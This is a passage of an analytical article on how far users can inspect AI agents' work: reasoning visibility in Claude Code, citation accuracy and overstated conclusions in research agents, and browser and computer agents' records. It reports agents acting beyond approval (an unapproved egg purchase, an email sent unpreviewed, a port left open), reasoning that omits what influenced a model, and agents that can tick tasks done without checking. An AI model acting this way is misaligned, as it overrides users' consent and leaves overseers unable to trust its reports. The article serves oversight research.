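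Anthropic later accepted part of the complaint in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which called medium effort "the wrong tradeoff" and said that the company had reversed the setting on 7 April. The update also described the bug that made Claude lose earlier reasoning. That bug began on 26 March, so it overlaps with only the last week of benvanik's data. A separate change to how thinking was displayed had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, which made it harder for Anthropic to find. A third fault, an instruction to write less, began after his data ended.

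The logs are a weak basis for comparing good weeks with bad ones. Most of the January records were lost, and judging from the percentages, the good period had only about 1,200 edits and the bad one about 15,000. Claude went from reading 21.8 files per edit in the week of 26 January to 6.3 a week later, before either change that Cherny named. benvanik's work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, across ten projects.

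One widely repeated figure is even weaker evidence. A script that caught Claude giving up early or avoiding responsibility was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But benvanik wrote the script in response to that behaviour, adding phrases to it after particular incidents, so it may have caught nothing earlier only because it wasn't running yet.

The data does show that by late February, Claude was reading much less before it made edits for one heavy user. This evidence comes from counting tool calls in the execution log, which doesn't require access to the model's reasoning. A user with enough sessions could do the same count today.

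Seeing the reasoning would have helped users in the dispute that followed. They had no simple way to confirm Cherny's statement that Claude was thinking as before, and Fortune (2026) reports that some felt "gaslit" by the company. When file names were collapsed in February, users could recover the missing detail from logs on their own machines. But McCanna looked for the reasoning in his logs and found a 600-character signature and no text (*The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*). Cherny's setting restores only a summary, which doesn't reveal how long the original reasoning was. benvanik asked for a count of thinking tokens with each response, like the one that OpenAI and Google return. A count would have let users test Cherny's claim without giving competitors anything to copy.

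### Would the full text be good evidence?

Even a user who could read all of a model's reasoning might not learn why it did what it did. A user replying to Cherny quoted a study in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints towards an answer and measured how often the reasoning mentioned a hint the model had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 39%. In most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would have found a plausible route to the answer but no mention of the hint that influenced it.

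The percentages probably don't apply to current agents, because both models are old and a planted hint in a test question is very different from a coding session with hundreds of tool calls. But current agents might fail in the same way, because they read many things that could influence them without appearing in their reasoning, such as a comment in a file or a sentence on a web page.

The bug in Claude Code is evidence that a model's reasoning text affects its work. According to Anthropic, losing its earlier reasoning made Claude forgetful and led it to make odd tool choices, which wouldn't have happened if the text had no effect. This counts against the strongest version of what some users concluded from the study, that a model makes up its reasoning afterwards. The reasoning can still leave out some of what led to the model's actions.

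So the reasoning is more useful when it contains a warning than when it doesn't. If the agent in the shop example had written "discounts are unrelated, skipping them", the reviewer would know to open discounts.py, whether or not that thought was the real reason the agent skipped them. If the reasoning never mentioned discounts, she could not conclude that the agent had considered them and found no problem, and she would know no more about them than she did from the diff.

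A summary can also omit a warning that appeared in the model's reasoning. The hint test measured only what models wrote in their reasoning, so we can't use it to estimate how often a summariser drops an admission. Researchers could measure this by rerunning the test and counting mentions of the hint in both the raw reasoning and the summary. They would need the company's help to get the raw reasoning from hosted models, but not from gpt-oss, because OpenAI designed its response format to include both.

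## What do research agents show of their searches and sources?

Users of a research agent may not be able to see the model's reasoning, but they can click a reference in its report and compare the page with the sentence that cites it. Because the agent didn't write that page, they can check the sentence without trusting the agent's account of its own work. They can't check a reasoning summary this way. Comparing a sentence with its source also doesn't require programming skills, unless the source is technical.

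The case for source lists is strong, but they link only to pages the agent chose to cite. To judge the research as a whole, the user would also want to know what the agent searched for, which searches found nothing, and which pages it read but didn't cite.

### What four products show

Before ChatGPT begins a deep research run, it shows the user a plan, which she can change. During the run, she can follow the agent's progress, interrupt it and adjust which sources it may use. The finished report includes a "sources used" section and an activity history, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* (as of 27 November 2026). OpenAI does not specify whether the history includes search queries, unused pages or failed searches, and the name "sources used" suggests that the list omits pages the agent read and discarded.

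Developers who run OpenAI's deep research through the API receive every intermediate step, including the search queries, any code the agent ran and summaries of its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API*. They could therefore show the queries to end users. In its *Deep research* guide, OpenAI asks developers to make inline citations clearly visible and clickable for end users.

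Someone who reads a ChatGPT Deep Research report can't assume that anyone approved the plan behind it. TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses* describes a countdown on the Start button that begins the research automatically if the user changes nothing for 60 seconds.

Gemini also presents a plan, with buttons to edit it or start the research, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* (January 2026). Google's *Gemini Deep Research* (June 2026) describes a "thinking panel" that shows users, during the run, what the model has learnt and what it intends to do next. Sridhar and Selvan (2025), who helped build the product, explained in *How Deep Research Works* that users could see the websites Gemini was browsing and open them while they waited. Afterwards, Gemini showed both the sources it had used in the report and those it had read but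 not used, because the model could still draw on the unused pages to answer follow-up questions.

Gemini Deep Research is the only one of the four products whose makers describe a separate list of pages read. But the talk is old by the standards of these products, and neither of Google's later pages mentions the distinction, failed searches, or what happens to the thinking panel once the report is done. A user may see some search terms before the run. Cottrill Research's *Assessing Gemini Deep Research With 2.5 Pro* found that an earlier version displayed key search terms before going ahead, but these were searches Gemini planned to make, which may differ from the ones it made.

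Anthropic's help page *Use research on Claude* (June 2026) describes much less. According to the page, Claude runs several searches that build on each other, decides what to investigate next, and returns "easy-to-check citations". The page doesn't mention a plan, an activity panel, search queries or a separate source list. The app may show some of these, but users wouldn't know from the page what to look for.

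Perplexity puts its sources closest to the text. AI Design Patterns' *Perplexity's citations teardown* (June 2026) reviews the product's ordinary answers, which are shorter than its Research reports. Each claim ends in a small label with the publisher's name, and "+3" on the label means that three more sources are cited. Clicking the label shows a title and an excerpt, and a button marked "10 sources" opens the full list beside the answer. The agent's activity gets far less space. "Completed 2 steps" expands to "Searching the web" and "Checking current predictions", with no list of the sites it fetched. In 2025, the blog post *Thoughts on Perplexity Deep Research, after 24 hours of heavy use* described Perplexity's Research mode as starting on the first query without asking clarifying questions, though that may have changed.

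| Product and date of the description | Search queries | Pages opened but not used | Failed searches | Activity display after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research, November 2026 | Not specified | Not specified; the list covers "sources used" | Not specified | Yes, as an activity history |
| Gemini Deep Research, 2025 to June 2026 | Some planned terms, in an older version | Yes, in 2025 | Not specified | Not specified |
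| Claude Research, June 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Perplexity, ordinary answers, June 2026 | Steps in plain words | No list of sites in the steps | Not specified | Yes, as a collapsed list of steps |

The column for failed searches has the fewest entries, and that information matters most when a report claims that something doesn't exist. The claim "No trial has tested this" may rest on a dozen careful searches or on one badly worded query. Neither produces a page to cite, so the reader can't tell from the source list which one the agent ran.

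### Returned, opened, cited and supporting

Products use the word "sources" loosely. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, a help page about ordinary answers, describes one button for both sources and "related links", which may not have contributed anything to the answer. A count of sources can refer to at least four different sets of pages.

Suppose a head teacher asks a research agent whether classroom air purifiers reduce the number of days pupils miss through illness. The agent runs six searches and writes a report concluding that they do.

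| Set | Number of pages | What the head teacher can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Returned by search | 60 | The search engine offered 60 results. The agent may have seen only a title and a few lines of each. |
| Opened | 25 | The software requested these pages. The model may have received the full text, part of it or an error message. |
| Cited | 12 | The agent linked these pages to sentences in the report. |
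| Supporting | 9 | Somebody compared these pages with the sentences that cite them and found that they match. |

Software can count the first three sets from the execution log, but the fourth requires a person or another model to judge what each page means. A page can support one sentence that cites it but not another, though the nine pages here support every sentence that cites them.

The first two counts are easy to mistake for thoroughness. Sixty results from six searches may just mean that the search engine returns ten at a time. Sridhar and Selvan recalled that some Gemini users treated the number of websites as a score and pushed it into the thousands. A reviewer at United Nations University used a research tool to compare the AI model Grok 3 with its rivals, and restricted the first test to scholarly papers. The tool scanned 120 academic websites but cited eight irrelevant sources,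 including one about a music centre in Banda Aceh, Indonesia.

The agent may not have opened all 12 pages it cites, so the number it opened and didn't use may not be 13. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 65 research questions, giving each model a web search tool. Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited, or 19%. Sonnet opened 34 of 1,458, or 2%. Each model opened none of the pages it cited in about two-thirds of its reports. Luna worked almost entirely from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph.

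These models ran through an API, so the consumer apps may read more. The researchers could tell which pages the models had read only because they had the log. A user with a list of links can't distinguish a page the agent read from one it saw in an excerpt. In the invented example, suppose the agent opened only 8 of the 12 pages it cited. The other 17 of the 25 pages it opened would then be pages it never cited. Ten of them might be duplicates or off the subject, and the other seven might be studies in which purifiers made no difference. The head teacher would want to see those seven, which would appear only in a list of pages opened.

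Such a list would also contain many useless pages. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents. Two of the researchers independently marked each page that a person would need to trace or verify the answer. Only 42% of the 497 page visits qualified. The rest included home pages, blocked pages and abandoned searches. Marking which pages the agent used, as Gemini did in 2025, lets a reader start with the useful ones and return to the others later.

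### How often do citations support the text?

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Its software split each report into sentences, matched each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. It then checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the subject, and whether the page supported the specific facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two judgements, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions to calibrate it.

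At least 94% of the leading commercial models' links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. The gap was clearest for GPT-5.4. Nearly all its links worked and 94% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported the facts in only 48% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result for factual support, at 77%. Both models now have successors.

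The third check was strict. A citation failed if the page contradicted the sentence, lacked the fact, or left the judge uncertain. The software also treated a link at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it. If the link was meant only for the last of three sentences, the first two could count as failures. So the figures don't mean that half the statements were false, and they may overstate how often a model misused a source. Still, a page without the fact is not much help to a reader trying to check a sentence.

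More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the fact check fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, though the links stayed about as relevant. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. Reports based on two tool calls may also score higher because they make fewer and simpler claims, which are easier to support. Either way, a high number of searches in an activity panel is no reason to trust the citations more.

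Other measurements vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, 2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across search engines and research agents. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites figures of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks. It also cites DRACO, a test built from 100 tasks that people had given Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These tests use different questions, products and rules for what counts as support, so comparing scores across them doesn't show which agent is better. All of them do show that a working link is far from a guarantee that the source supports the claim.

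Even accurate citations can add up to a misleading report. Suppose an agent cites nine pages, each about a school where illness fell after purifiers arrived, and concludes that purifiers "reliably cut absence", though most of those schools also opened their windows more. Every citation might pass a fact check. Singha Roy and colleagues call this "smoothing", which means drawing a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the sources warrant. In one of their examples, an agent wrote that a method for training AI on data from several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the differences between their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the evidence they collected, the method reduces both problems without eliminating either.

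The study measured smoothing in the main conclusions of reports by seven systems. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another for limits and counterevidence. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more counting as materially smoothed. Depending on the set of questions, 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 23% to 32% of Luna's.

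The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, and one person's scores were used to check the model's. The model was within one point of that person's score 93% of the time, but the person agreed with only 62% of its decisions to flag a conclusion as materially smoothed. The true rates could therefore be much lower, though only a very large error could account for the whole gap between Gemini and Luna.

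The same experiment tested whether reading the pages helps by giving Luna and Sonnet the full text of the documents they had cited. This lowered smoothing a little. Telling the models to match their claims to the evidence also had a limited effect on its own. Doing both cut the share of materially smoothed conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Showing which pages an agent had opened would thus give readers a relevant warning, but an agent that had opened them all could still overstate its findings.

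None of these tests measures whether the sources are reliable. A purifier company's blog could fully support the sentence that cites it and still be unreliable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, to the reliability of that source. Readers can do part of this checking quickly when they can see the publisher's name. Perplexity's labels, for example, would show the head teacher that a claim came from a manufacturer before she clicked anything.

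### Checking a few links

A head teacher who wants an answer by Friday probably won't read all 12 cited pages, but she could check some of them. If 3 of the 12 don't support the report and she picks at random, she has a 25% chance of finding a bad citation by opening one page, about 62% by opening three, and about 84% by opening five. She would do better to start with the claims her decision depends on, because a wrong date in the introduction matters less than a wrong figure for absence.

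These odds hold only if she recognises a bad citation when she sees one. A glance isn't enough, because the link will nearly always work and the page will usually be about the right subject. Onweller and colleagues warn that this may give users a false sense of trust. Sridhar and Selvan give the example of a search for the best roller coaster for children that returns a list of the top ten roller coasters. The page is relevant, but it doesn't answer the question unless it also covers which rides suit children. A reader who opens it to check a recommendation has to look for that detail.

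In Perplexity, a user can highlight a passage and choose "Check sources" to have the product look at the evidence for it, although AI Design Patterns notes that people may never find the command, since it appears only after they select text. The check saves time, but the user is again relying on the product's judgement unless she opens the pages herself. An excerpt in a pop-up has a milder form of the same weakness, because it may leave out an exception stated in the source's next sentence.

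### What the links leave out

A web address often doesn't reproduce the page the agent saw. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent looks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit by searching for the city, applying a student filter and sorting the results by price. If the source link opens the site without those settings, the user sees a different list and has to repeat the search to tell whether the agent missed a cheaper apartment or searched in the wrong place. In the train example, a link to the booking site might likewise not show whether "Refundable fares only" was on. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that reopens pages with the agent's settings restored.

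Web pages can also change after an agent reads them. Sites update prices, publishers correct articles, and some pages disappear or move behind a paywall. If a page doesn't contain the figure in the report, the agent may have invented it, or the page may have changed. The reader can't tell which from the link alone. A dated copy of the text the agent received would settle the question, and the execution log may contain one, but the reader doesn't get the log.

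Searches the agent never made are harder to notice. The agent might have used all six of its searches about air purifiers to look for evidence that they reduce illness, without looking for trials that found no effect. The head teacher could then get the wrong answer even if all 12 pages were good and all 12 summaries were fair. A list of the queries might let her notice the omission, just as a list of files might let a programmer notice that a coding agent never opened the code that handles discounts.

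Users can cause such gaps themselves. ChatGPT lets them limit research to chosen websites, and Gemini lets them switch off Google Search and use only their own files and email. These controls are sensible, but a colleague who later receives the report may not know about the restriction and may assume there is no outside criticism because the report mentions none.

The plan is ordinary users' best protection against gaps in the research, because it lists topics before the agent has found pages for them. Sridhar and Selvan describe an agent researching athletic scholarships for shot put that has found the requirements for Division I of American college sport but not yet for Divisions II and III. If it stopped there, the source list would show several good pages about Division I without showing that the other two were missing. A reader could find the gap by comparing those pages with a plan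 that named all three divisions. If the plan also left out Divisions II and III, the reader would have to know already that they exist.

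## What do browser and computer-use agents show?

Browser agents fill in forms on websites, send messages and pay for things, whereas research agents may misread a website but don't change it. Computer-use agents do similar work in desktop programs by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Mistakes by browser and computer-use agents can cost the user money or affect other people, and much of the evidence is held by a shop, a train company or whoever received the message.

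Browser and computer-use agents should be easier to watch than a coding agent in a terminal, because almost anyone can follow a web page. But users are often away during the run, and what they find when they return depends heavily on the product.

### OpenAI's agents since Operator

OpenAI has replaced its browser agent repeatedly since 2025. It started that year with Operator, which worked in a remote browser. Operator needed the user's approval before "finalizing any significant action", according to Futurism's *Double Agent*, and handed the user control of the browser to enter a password or card number. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced its successor, ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with deep research. In October, OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, as International Business Times'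 *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports, and ChatGPT agent is no longer available either.

ChatGPT agent let users switch between an activity view, which showed its reasoning and actions, and a desktop view, which showed a simplified picture of its windows, according to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in MIT's AI Agent Index. On-screen narration also described what it was doing. On some sites, it used a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision. The agent in Atlas did much the same, and paused on the sites of banks and similar institutions to make sure the user was watching.

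It also left a fairly good record. Its screenshots and browsing history stayed with the conversation until the user deleted them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. The traveller in the train example could in principle have gone back to see the fare page as the agent saw it. But the agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which protected passwords and card details. If the traveller took over to pay, the screenshots would stop at the payment page.

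OpenAI now directs people to ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, which has a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (as of 28 November 2026) says the agent keeps working after the user closes her laptop. She can follow its progress in the conversation, or ask for a link that gives her control of the browser. By default, the agent asks before opening a new website. She can instead let ChatGPT judge the addresses itself, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Whatever she chooses, the agent should ask in the chat before doing anything that is hard to reverse or that commits her to something, such as a booking or a payment.

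Judging by its documentation, OpenAI's new agent gives users less to inspect after a run than the old one did. OpenAI advises users to check the result and its sources before relying on it, and lists screenshots among the things to check for safety. The help page doesn't mention a list of steps or a replay, and doesn't specify whether the screenshots remain available after the run. The app may show more than the page describes.

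Meanwhile, the agent can now do damage in more ways. In July 2026, OpenAI told users to use the cloud browser only on public websites that required no sign-in or payment. Four months later, the browser could work in signed-in accounts, and it stays signed in between tasks until the sign-ins expire. Taking over the browser is the surest way to see the real page, but that did not always work either. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, a test from August, reports that the agent sometimes asked the reviewer to take over and then showed a frozen screen.

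Users who stay at their desks while the agent works can see more. ChatGPT's desktop app has its own browser, where the user and the agent see the same page, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* (July 2026). The browser also keeps a history, which the user can delete. This list of pages has the same gap as a research agent's source list and would not normally show which filters were on.

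ChatGPT can also act in the user's ordinary Chrome browser, where she is already signed in to her accounts, and in desktop programs. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* (August 2026) mentions an optional feature called Computer History, which captures activity in apps and websites the user selects so that ChatGPT can help her find, for instance, the document she was editing yesterday. The feature is not intended as a log of the agent's work.

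### Claude and OpenClaw

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, appears in a panel beside the page. According to Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude in Chrome* (March 2026), it puts the tabs it opens into a separate group with its own colour, so the user can tell them from her own.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, has a browser inside its desktop app. In August 2026, Anthropic described Claude as clicking, typing and filling in forms there "while you watch". Links in the task's transcript open in the same browser, so a user who comes back later can revisit the pages, though she will see them as they are by then. She can also steer the task from her phone while the desktop app stays open, but then she probably isn't watching the browser.

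Google and Microsoft have also added AI to Chrome and Edge, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser*, so many people will come across an agent like this in a browser they already use.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own machines. It can run commands, browse the web, read and write files, and send messages by email, WhatsApp or Telegram. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) examines how students used it. A chat window displayed the agent's actions and reasoning, and a terminal beside it showed its file operations. The version in the study sent emails and wrote files without presenting them for approval. The researchers complain that users of current agents can't review a structured log of what the agent did and why.

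| Product and date of the description | During the run | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 to 2026 (withdrawn) | Activity view, desktop view, narration | Screenshots and browsing history, kept with the chat |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | Progress in the chat; a link to take over | Result and sources; no step list or replay described |
| ChatGPT desktop browser, July 2026 | The live page | Browsing history |
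| Claude Cowork's browser, August 2026 | The live page | Task transcript with links |
| OpenClaw, in a study from July 2026 | Actions and reasoning in the chat; file operations in a terminal | No structured log, according to the researchers |

### Why there is no diff

A diff compares copies from before and after the agent's work, but a browser agent doesn't have both copies of a website that belongs to someone else. Revisiting the site is a poor substitute because the page may have changed by then, as a research agent's sources may have.

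The traveller also can't test the result as a programmer would. A programmer can rerun the tests as often as he likes, at almost no cost. The traveller can repeat the search, but she can't repeat the purchase without buying a second ticket.

A sent email is in some respects easier to check than a web page, because the exact text is in the "Sent" folder. But Shi and DiFranzo point out that a sent message can't be taken back, whereas a programmer can restore an earlier version of a project. A contact form on a company's website may be harder both to check and to undo, since many forms give the sender no copy.

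This makes the timing of a check more important than it is for code. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after payment "records consent too late". They found that only 6 of the 63 papers and documents they reviewed clearly described where in a run the checkpoints fall. They don't recommend asking about everything, because people who get many approval requests soon click through them without thinking. OpenAI's arrangement fits this advice, with one rule for visiting sites and a stricter one for commitments, but it works only if the agent recognises a commitment when it reaches one.

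Operator's approval rule for purchases can fail. In February 2025, according to AARP, the agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without approval during a test by Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler.

### Evidence from one purchase

Suppose the traveller lets her agent buy the train ticket as well as find it. As before, it mistakes the non-refundable £38 Saver fare for a refundable one and picks it. She can check some of the steps with the train company or her bank, without relying on the agent's report, but others leave no evidence she can access.

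| Step | Evidence outside the agent's own account |
|---|---|
| 1. Search, filter and sort the fares | None that she can see |
| 2. Choose the 18:15 Saver over the 19:15 Flex | The order page names the fare she got, but not the one she missed |
| 3. Enter her name and email address | The order page |
| 4. Leave "Send me offers" ticked | Her account settings, or the first advertisement |
| 5. Ask "Buy the 18:15 ticket for £38?" | None; the question and her answer are in the chat |
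| 6. Pay with her card | The receipt and the bank statement |
| 7. Save the card for next time | The payment settings in her account |
| 8. Report "Refundable ticket booked" | None; she has to compare the report with the receipt |

The receipt is the best evidence here. The train company wrote it, it describes this ticket, and it contains the words "no refund". Someone who reads it will find the mistake in seconds, which she could not do with the step list. The bank statement is just as independent but much less useful, because it shows only that the company took £38.

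The receipt arrives after she has paid, so the last good moment to find the mistake is step 5, when the agent asks for her approval. What she learns there depends on how the agent words the question. Here it gives the correct train and price but omits the fare type, and she'll probably say yes. If the agent has mistaken the ticket for a refundable one, it may also include that in the question, and her approval would then rest on the same error as the final report.

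She could instead open the live browser at step 5 and look at the basket. The basket would show her nearly everything the receipt would, while she can still cancel. Checking it takes about as long as answering the question carefully, so a product could reasonably put a picture of the basket next to the question.

The basket and the receipt don't show her what she could have bought instead. The Flex ticket appears only in the search results, which nobody but the agent saw. Fowler's receipt would likewise have shown that he paid $31 for eggs, but not what other eggs cost that day.

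Steps 4 and 7 are easy to overlook because they don't affect whether the traveller gets to London. They leave her with unwanted advertisements and a stored card number, and she'd have to visit two settings pages to discover them, which she has no particular reason to do. A sign-in can also stay active in the agent's browser after the task, and OpenAI lets users clear it in the settings.

### What people think they have delegated

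An agent on a personal computer can leave behind much more than a saved card. In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) examined how well people understand this, using OpenClaw as a case study.

They began by collecting documents about the agent: official documentation, security advisories, reports of malicious add-ons, news stories and tutorials. They recorded each incident in the same format, noting what was at stake and when the problem arose, from deciding to install the agent to trying to remove it. They don't state how many documents they gathered or how they searched, so the collection can't show how common any problem is. They used it mainly to write realistic questions for the next stage of the study.

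They then interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 38. Some were not technical, some configured AI tools themselves, and some had deployed agents professionally or inspected them for security. Several had used OpenClaw or something similar, while others knew it only from tutorials, news or friends. The researchers presented them with two situations. In one, the agent installs a third-party "skill" (an add-on that gives OpenClaw new abilities). In the other, it gets a programming project running and changes the computer's settings along the way.

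Twelve of the 16 participants sensed that skills were risky but couldn't explain what a skill could do. One didn't know whether to picture a browser extension, a script or a cleverer prompt, and noted that these carry very different levels of danger. Some assumed that the agent would stop and ask before each important step. People who thought of documents and passwords often forgot about browser data, scheduled tasks and programs left running in the background. Fourteen had started using these agents because of urgency, pressure or other people's influence, and few would regularly inspect a skill's code before installing it.

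Several people were unsure that they could ever remove the agent. They realised that deleting the application might leave its packages, settings and stored passwords behind. One said the worrying part was that "afterward I may have no idea what else it changed".

Participants consistently asked for a way to see afterwards what had happened, in addition to warnings beforehand. But Peng and Li had shown them rough designs for such displays and asked which ones were useful, so the interviews are better evidence of which kind of record people prefer than of how much they want one. One participant cared most about a summary of what was still there, and less about a log of earlier events.

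### A display of lasting effects

Peng and Li designed a display called AgentTrace around these answers. It has five parts:

- a timeline of the main steps, which expand to show the details
- a map of the files, settings, websites and other resources the agent touched
- a history of permissions, with the account and tool behind each action and whether the user approved it
- an explanation of what prompted each action, such as the user's request, a skill's instructions or a web page
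- a summary of changes that remain after the task

The last part differs most from the traces in current products. In one test scenario, an agent completes its task but also opens a network port, through which other programs can connect to the computer, and leaves something running in the background. A step list would include both actions among the other steps, whereas the summary lists them as still in place, with the reason they matter.

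Twelve new participants each worked through three scenarios with both AgentTrace and a more conventional display, a chat-style summary with a simplified text log. They answered 84.7% of factual questions correctly with AgentTrace and 61.3% with the conventional display. They also found more of the 5 planted risky actions with AgentTrace (3.8, compared with 2.1), and their cleanup plans scored higher (3.4 out of 4, compared with 1.6). With AgentTrace they could name the settings file or the scheduled task, whereas with the summary they tended to say they would "uninstall it".

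These are large differences, but the comparison favoured the new display. Peng and Li scored the clean-up plans by whether they mentioned details such as changed files, ports and scheduled tasks, which AgentTrace lists under their own heading. They don't say whether the simplified log contained all the same facts. If it didn't, the result shows that people do better with more information, which is less interesting than if they did better with the same information arranged differently. Participants also saw every scenario twice. The researchers varied the order to even out the effect of practice, but 12 people may have been too few for this to work completely.

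The study also doesn't show whether AgentTrace would cause false alarms. All three scenarios contained something suspicious, and the scores counted only the planted actions that people found, so someone who distrusted every line would have scored well.

Participants' confidence in judging safety rose from 3.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, but they still missed about a quarter of the risky actions. Peng and Li interpret this and similar ratings as a sign of better-calibrated trust. But people can't report whether their own trust is well calibrated, so to measure it, the researchers would have needed to compare each person's confidence with their correct and incorrect answers.

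AgentTrace is also a mock-up. Making it work on a real machine would be harder than drawing the display, because it would need software that records every changed file, package and setting, along with the agent's actions and the permissions that allowed them.

### The email nobody previewed

Pochampally and colleagues had people use the real OpenClaw, with invented documents and a test email account. They chose 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech from 64 survey respondents. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. In sessions of about 45 minutes, the students gave the agent five everyday tasks and rated it from 1 to 5 after each one. The last column here shows how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

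| Task, in the order the students did them | Success | Trust | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky. Most thought the text was adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had asked first. They conclude that people will often tolerate imperfect output but not an unauthorised action that others can see and nobody can undo.

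Little evidence supports the first half of that conclusion. In four of the five tasks, the students saw hardly any imperfect output, with success ratings between 4.30 and 4.80. Only the email task had a middling rating, and trust fell there, so some of the lost trust may come from the quality of the message. To separate the effect of quality from the effect of acting unasked, the researchers would need one task in which the agent gave a poor answer and took no action, and another in which it wrote an excellent email and sent it unasked.

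"Unauthorised" is also debatable, because the task was to write and send an email. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought it should have paused for a review. That is reasonable, because people who say "send it" before seeing the wording may not mean to approve whatever the assistant writes. Designers therefore can't rely on the original request to show what the user has agreed to.

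The researchers are cautious about comparing this with the assignment task, which had the highest stakes but drew no similar reaction. In that task, the agent only named a file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. The two tasks differ in several ways, so the study can't establish whether irreversibility, the presence of another person or something else made the difference. Every student also did the tasks in the same order. The result depends partly on the version of OpenClaw used, which didn't ask before acting, so an agent with OpenAI's confirmation rule might have drawn no complaint.

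The students could watch the agent's actions on one side of the screen and its file operations on the other, but this didn't help them stop the email, because sending takes an instant and was over by the time a line about it appeared. The live view didn't keep them fully informed about slower actions either. In the scheduling task, 8 of the 20 were surprised to find that OpenClaw had saved a file in their folder, and one complained that the agent hadn't reported it.

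After the session, 15 students asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. The study measured what they wanted and how they felt, so it doesn't show how carefully they would have read a preview. The email to a professor drew on meeting notes and project files, so a student who glanced at a polite, well-written draft and pressed "Send" could have passed on a wrong detail from the notes.

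## Do an agent's plans, to-do lists and final reports match what it did?

People who come back to a finished run usually read the agent's closing message first. Some products also show a to-do list with every item ticked. The model writes both, so their reliability depends on how accurately it reports its own work. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, because their software stores every tool call and researchers can compare those records with what the agent reported.

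### Who ticks the boxes

In Claude Code, the model manages its to-do list by calling tools, just as it calls a tool to read a file. According to Anthropic's guide (as of 24 November 2026), Claude calls TaskCreate to add an item, which starts as "pending". It calls TaskUpdate to mark the item in progress when it begins the work, and again to mark it completed. Codex's update_plan tool works in much the same way.

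According to the guide, Claude marks an item as completed when the task "finishes successfully", but Claude also decides whether the task has. If the agent in the delivery-fee example had put "Check effect on discounts" on its list, it could have ticked that item without opening discounts.py, and the list would have looked the same as if it had done the check.

Claude can also delete items it no longer needs. This keeps the list tidy, but a user who returns to find all four items ticked may not realise that there were once five. According to Anthropic, each call to TodoWrite, an older tool, replaced the whole list, so the model could drop an item by leaving it out of the next call. A user could still find the missing item in the execution log, which keeps the earlier calls.

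Anthropic doesn't describe any built-in check that an item must pass before Claude can tick it off. Users can add one with a hook, a script that runs when Claude marks a task as completed. According to *Hook Stdout Schema Reference*, an unofficial guide, the hook can block the tick and send Claude the reason. A programmer could have the hook run the full set of tests and block the tick if any fail. The tick would then be better evidence that the work was done correctly, but only for what the tests cover.

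Claude Code's /goal command offers a weaker check. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that the user sets a condition, such as "all tests pass", and a small, fast model checks after each turn whether it holds. If it doesn't, Claude continues. Anthropic points out that the model doing the work therefore doesn't decide when the work is done. But the second model bases its decision on the condition and the conversation so far, according to the software firm Inventive HQ. It might detect that Claude never ran the tests, but a script that runs them is more reliable.

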